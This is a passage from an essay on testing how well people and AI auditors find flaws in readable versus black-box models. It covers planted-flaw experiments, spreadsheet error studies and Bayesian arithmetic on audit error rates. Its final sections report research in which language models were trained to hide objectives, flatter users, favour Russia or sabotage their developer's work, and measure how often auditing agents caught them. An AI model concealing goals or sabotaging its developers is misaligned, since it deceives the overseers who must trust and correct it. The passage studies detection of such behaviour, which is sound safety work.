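score = (stability + fewness of rules + shortness of rules) / 3.

Each part ranges from 0 to 1. Stability is the overlap between the rules an algorithm learns in repeated runs. If two runs produce ten rules each and share six, the overlap is 2 × 6 / 20 = 0.6.

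The score can rank a model above one that is easier to follow. When the task was to predict which party would win US House elections, a random forest scored 0.489 and a single decision tree 0.251. The forest's rules had only about two conditions each, fewer than any other model's in the comparison, which partly made up for its low stability. But a person has to combine the answers of many trees to work out what the forest predicts, while the single tree requires following only one path.

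A model's score also depends on which models it is compared with, because the method rescales the counts across all of them. In predicting the parties' vote shares, the forest had thousands of rules and scored only 0.08, and including it raised the smaller models' scores.

Stability measures the learning algorithm's consistency more than the reader's understanding. An algorithm that learned the asthma rule in every run would get a perfect stability score for that rule. Renaming "prior arrests" to "X7" would not change a model's stability score.

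*Why Do Tree Ensemble Approximators Not Outperform the Recursive-Rule eXtraction Algorithm?* (2024) proposes a better count, the average number of conditions behind a prediction. In a rule list, this count includes the conditions in all earlier rules. Suppose 30% of people match the first rule of the reoffending list, 20% match the second and 50% reach the last. The average is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.7 conditions. In tests on ten datasets, a method that produces rule lists often had the fewest rules but did badly on this measure.

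This count is consistent with Piltaver and colleagues' finding that what matters most is how deep in the tree a reader must go to answer a question. But it only measures how much people have to read. To measure what they understand, researchers have to ask them questions with known answers. Four kinds of test would cover most of what an auditor needs.

### Predicting the output at matched accuracy

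The first test combines forward and counterfactual simulation. One group sees a rule-based model, another sees a black box with its usual explanation, and both groups predict their model's outputs. The two models should be equally accurate and give the same outputs on the test cases. Otherwise the more accurate model may seem easier to understand, because people can predict its outputs by working out the right answer.

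Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues gave their eight-input price formula the same starting value and the same weights for bathrooms and floor area as their two-input formula, and fitted only the other six weights. They then chose apartments for which the two formulas' rounded predictions agreed.

To compare how well people predict the outputs of a rule list and a neural network, researchers would have to pick cases where the two models agree. These may be unusually easy, so they should include some where both models are wrong and common sense doesn't help. One group would see the rule list, another the neural network, and a third neither model, to show how many outputs people can guess. If the third group gets 70% right, the neural-network group 72% and the rule-list group 85%, the rule list has added 15 points and the neural network 2.

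For counterfactual simulation, researchers can run the model to check each change that participants suggest. The questions should include cases like Carla's, where the obvious change isn't enough.

Passing the test would show that people can work out what the model does in individual cases. They may still be unable to state its rules, as some of Baer and colleagues' participants were, or to recognise a bad rule.

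### Hiding the variable names

The second test addresses Wentworth's argument that interpretability comes mostly from labels. Researchers prepare three versions of a model, one with the real variable names, one with codes such as X1 and X2, and one with the real names swapped. Each group of participants sees one version, predicts some outputs and looks for a faulty rule. Other groups do the same with a black box, whose inputs also have names.

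If codes replace the names in a rule list, people should still predict its outputs well but find far fewer faults. If fault-finding falls by the same amount for the black box, the names help with both models and can't be an advantage of rules.

The version with swapped names tests whether people notice that a model makes no sense. Kaur, Nori and colleagues ran a similar test in *Interpreting Interpretability*, in a survey of 197 data scientists. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the names on the charts so that the inputs with the smallest effects appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, especially if they had a readable additive model instead of a black box with SHAP values. However, they weren't significantly more likely to voice suspicions, and most participants rated the model ready for use whichever charts they saw.

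People who pass with swapped names have shown that they compare the rules with what they know about the world. An auditor still has to check the real names against the records to find out whether they are accurate.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

An auditor who finds a fault will want to know what happens if the developer fixes it. In the third test, therefore, people see a model and a proposed change to one rule, and predict which outputs will change and by how much. This measures whether people can still predict the effects of a change when the model lacks semantic modularity.

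For the reoffending list, the edit might delete the first rule and leave the other probabilities unchanged. Participants would have to work out that this lowers Adam's output, doesn't affect Ben's, and gives a 45-year-old with five arrests a probability of 0.10. Some cases must be unaffected, or participants could score well by always answering that the output changes. For a Bayesian network, the edit might slightly raise the alarm's false-alarm rate, which greatly lowers the probability of a burglary.

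Testing a neural network requires a comparable edit, such as switching off a neuron that researchers have described. If people can't use the description to predict the result, it is less useful for repairs than a rule.

Spreadsheets show why a test should check whether people can correct a model's errors as well as notice them. Like rules, spreadsheet formulas are explicit and anyone can read them. In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, Bishop and McDaid (2008) asked 13 professionals to correct a spreadsheet with planted errors. One formula took a figure from the wrong cell of another sheet. Eleven of the professionals noticed the error, but six of those 11 replaced the formula with another wrong one.

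People who pass can probably change the model without breaking something else. They may still not know which change it needs.

### Planting flaws

The fourth test comes closest to a real audit. Researchers give auditors several models, some of which contain a deliberate flaw, and ask them which ones are flawed and how. A useful design would settle these points in advance:

1. Some models are sound, and the auditors don't know how many. Without sound models, an auditor who always reported a flaw would get a perfect score.
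2. The same flaw goes into both kinds of model. The simplest way is to put it in the training data, as the hospitals' treatment of asthma did by accident, and then confirm that both models learned it.
3. Flawed and sound models are about equally accurate on ordinary tests.
4. Every auditor has the same time and the same stated access, for example the full model and 1,000 test cases but no outcome data.
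5. An auditor gets credit only for naming the flaw, with a fixed number of guesses.

*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes a simpler design, in which people see a sound model and a faulty one with similar accuracy and choose which they prefer. But someone who guesses will be right half the time, and real auditors don't get a sound copy to compare with.

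The time limit matters because people can make up for complexity by working more slowly. According to *Thinking is Bad* (2008), people find fewer errors when they inspect faster, and a session should cover no more than about 200 lines of code in about two hours. A list of 20 rules fits easily into one session, but Piriyakulkij and colleagues' 4,000-line game model would need 20 sessions.

If a model can explain its answers, a test also needs to control the auditor's access to those explanations. *Pando* (2026) plants decision rules in language models and varies whether the model's explanation is true, false or missing. If the explanation is true, an auditor can learn the rule by asking, so the experiment can't show whether examining the model's inner workings helps.

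A good result on a test with planted flaws would show how often auditors with a given level of access and amount of time find flaws of the kind planted. It would provide little evidence about how often they find other kinds.

### What people find in readable logic

Bishop and McDaid planted 42 errors in their spreadsheet. The professionals corrected 72% of them, and 34 accounting and finance students corrected 58%. People who looked at more cells corrected more errors.

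One error closely resembled a wrong threshold in a rule list. A formula meant to give a warning when spending exceeded 70,000 used 7,000 instead. The correct limit was written on the sheet, yet only 38% of the professionals fixed the formula, compared with 58% of the students. Nearly all the professionals had checked the formula exactly twice. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the professionals may have understood its logic so easily that they didn't look closely at the number. The gap between the groups could be due to chance because there were only 13 professionals, but eight of the 13 left a visible error in a one-line rule.

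Teams find more errors than individuals. In an experiment described in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016), individuals found 63% of the errors in a spreadsheet and teams of three found 83%. If each person had missed errors independently, three people would have found 1 − 0.37³, or about 95%. The shortfall suggests that people tend to miss the same errors. Program code can be much harder to check than a spreadsheet. In a study cited in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007), individuals caught 23% of the errors planted in code and teams of three caught 44%.

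Spreadsheets don't learn from data, so their errors differ from the asthma rule. Kaur and colleagues, including Caruana, came closer to that kind of error in an experiment before their survey. They gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000, with charts of how it worked. Six people had an additive model and five had a black box with SHAP values. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six common problems the test covered.

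Four of the problems were in the data columns, and participants succeeded on these only 11 times out of 44. For example, the researchers had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced a sharp spike in the chart. Four of the 11 participants were suspicious. One of the others said that 38 seemed to have the strongest positive influence and, though unsure why, concluded that it "makes sense".

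These results are poor given how easy the scoring was. The questions directed people to the relevant columns, and any sign of confusion counted as noticing the problem. A trained person can evidently accept a flaw that a readable model makes visible. The experiment had only five or six people per tool, too few to show whether the additive model was any better than the black box.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) did include a sound model. They asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells image classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs, the model's answers, and heatmaps of the parts of each image that influenced the answer. They then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

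One flawed model had learned to rely on the background of the photographs. Most people noticed that the heatmaps didn't highlight what they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. With two kinds of heatmap, its median rating was 2 and the sound model's was 4. With the third kind, both models had a median of 3. People were much firmer in rejecting a model trained on wrong labels, but mainly because its answers were wrong, which they could have seen without an explanation.

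### Language models with hidden objectives

The most elaborate planted-flaw tests use language models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 test in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it, then asked four teams of people to find out what was wrong. Three succeeded. With so few teams, that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

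In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single AI agent attempting the same task found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. The rate rose to 42% when the system pooled findings from many agents working in parallel. Another agent found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models, though a person had to review the many conversations it produced. Anthropic cautions that it also used the hidden-objective task while developing the agents, so the results may be too favourable.

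Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 56 models. They trained each to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

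Tools for examining the model's inner workings were less useful than the best methods of questioning it. Anthropic had found such tools important for the 2025 task, so the value of access to a model's inner workings seems to depend on the flaw. Results also depended on how researchers planted the flaw. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs with the training method that was easiest to audit and 22.2% with the hardest, for the same behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones.

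All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the test can't measure false alarms. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included two sound models alongside three they had trained to sabotage their developer's work openly. A researcher using an automated auditor's reports classified all five correctly within a two-hour limit. The auditor's own summary and scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs, because the clear evidence it had recorded against the other two was lost among thousands of conversations.

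A perfect score on five models is encouraging but weak evidence that an auditor's error rates are low. An auditor who catches 60% of flawed models would catch all three flawed ones about 22% of the time, and one who wrongly flags half of all sound models would clear both sound ones 25% of the time.

### How much a clean result tells us

Suppose we knew the error rates. Imagine that 20% of models have a serious flaw, and that auditors catch 60% of flawed models and raise a false alarm on 10% of sound ones. For 1,000 models, the results would be:

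| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Sound | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the 800 models that the auditors clear, 80 are flawed, so a cleared model has a 10% chance of being flawed, half the 20% chance before the audit. Of the 200 they flag, 80 are sound, so a developer who disputes a finding will be right 40% of the time.

In general, if p is the share of flawed models, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

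P(flawed given cleared) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

If the detection rate were 45%, the probability that a cleared model is flawed would be 110/830, or about 0.13. Making models readable enough to raise detection from 45% to 60% would therefore lower that probability by only about three percentage points, although it would expose 30 more flawed models in every 1,000 audited.

A second auditor would help. If two auditors made mistakes independently and a model had to satisfy both, 32 flawed models and 648 sound ones would pass, and the risk that a passing model is flawed would fall to about 0.05, but 152 sound models would fail instead of 80. The experiments with teams suggest that the real reduction in risk would be smaller, because people miss the same things.

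### How many audits a comparison needs

Now suppose researchers want to know whether auditors really do catch 60% of flaws in rule-based models and 45% in black boxes. They accept a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting the real one (the power). The standard formula gives the number of audits in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) / (0.60 − 0.45)² ≈ 170.

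The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Detecting a larger difference takes fewer audits. If the rates were 60% and 30%, about 40 audits per group would be enough.

Only audits of flawed models count towards these 170, because a sound model has no flaw to detect. If half the models are sound, each group needs 340 audits, which take 680 hours at two hours each.

The audits must also be independent. If one skilled person does five of them, the results will tend to agree, and the sample must be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of audits per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With five audits each and a correlation of 0.1, the 170 becomes 238. The flaws must vary too, because an experiment with 170 auditors and a single planted flaw would give a precise result for that flaw only.

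Anthropic considers it nearly impossible to recruit enough expert auditors for statistically meaningful results, and a person who has learned the answer can't repeat the same test. AI agents can start afresh each time, so Sheshadri and colleagues could run 896 investigations with each set of tools. The same approach would work for rule lists and neural networks trained on medical or lending records. It would measure how much readable rules help an AI auditor, but researchers would still need experiments with people to find out whether a doctor or a defence lawyer benefits as much.
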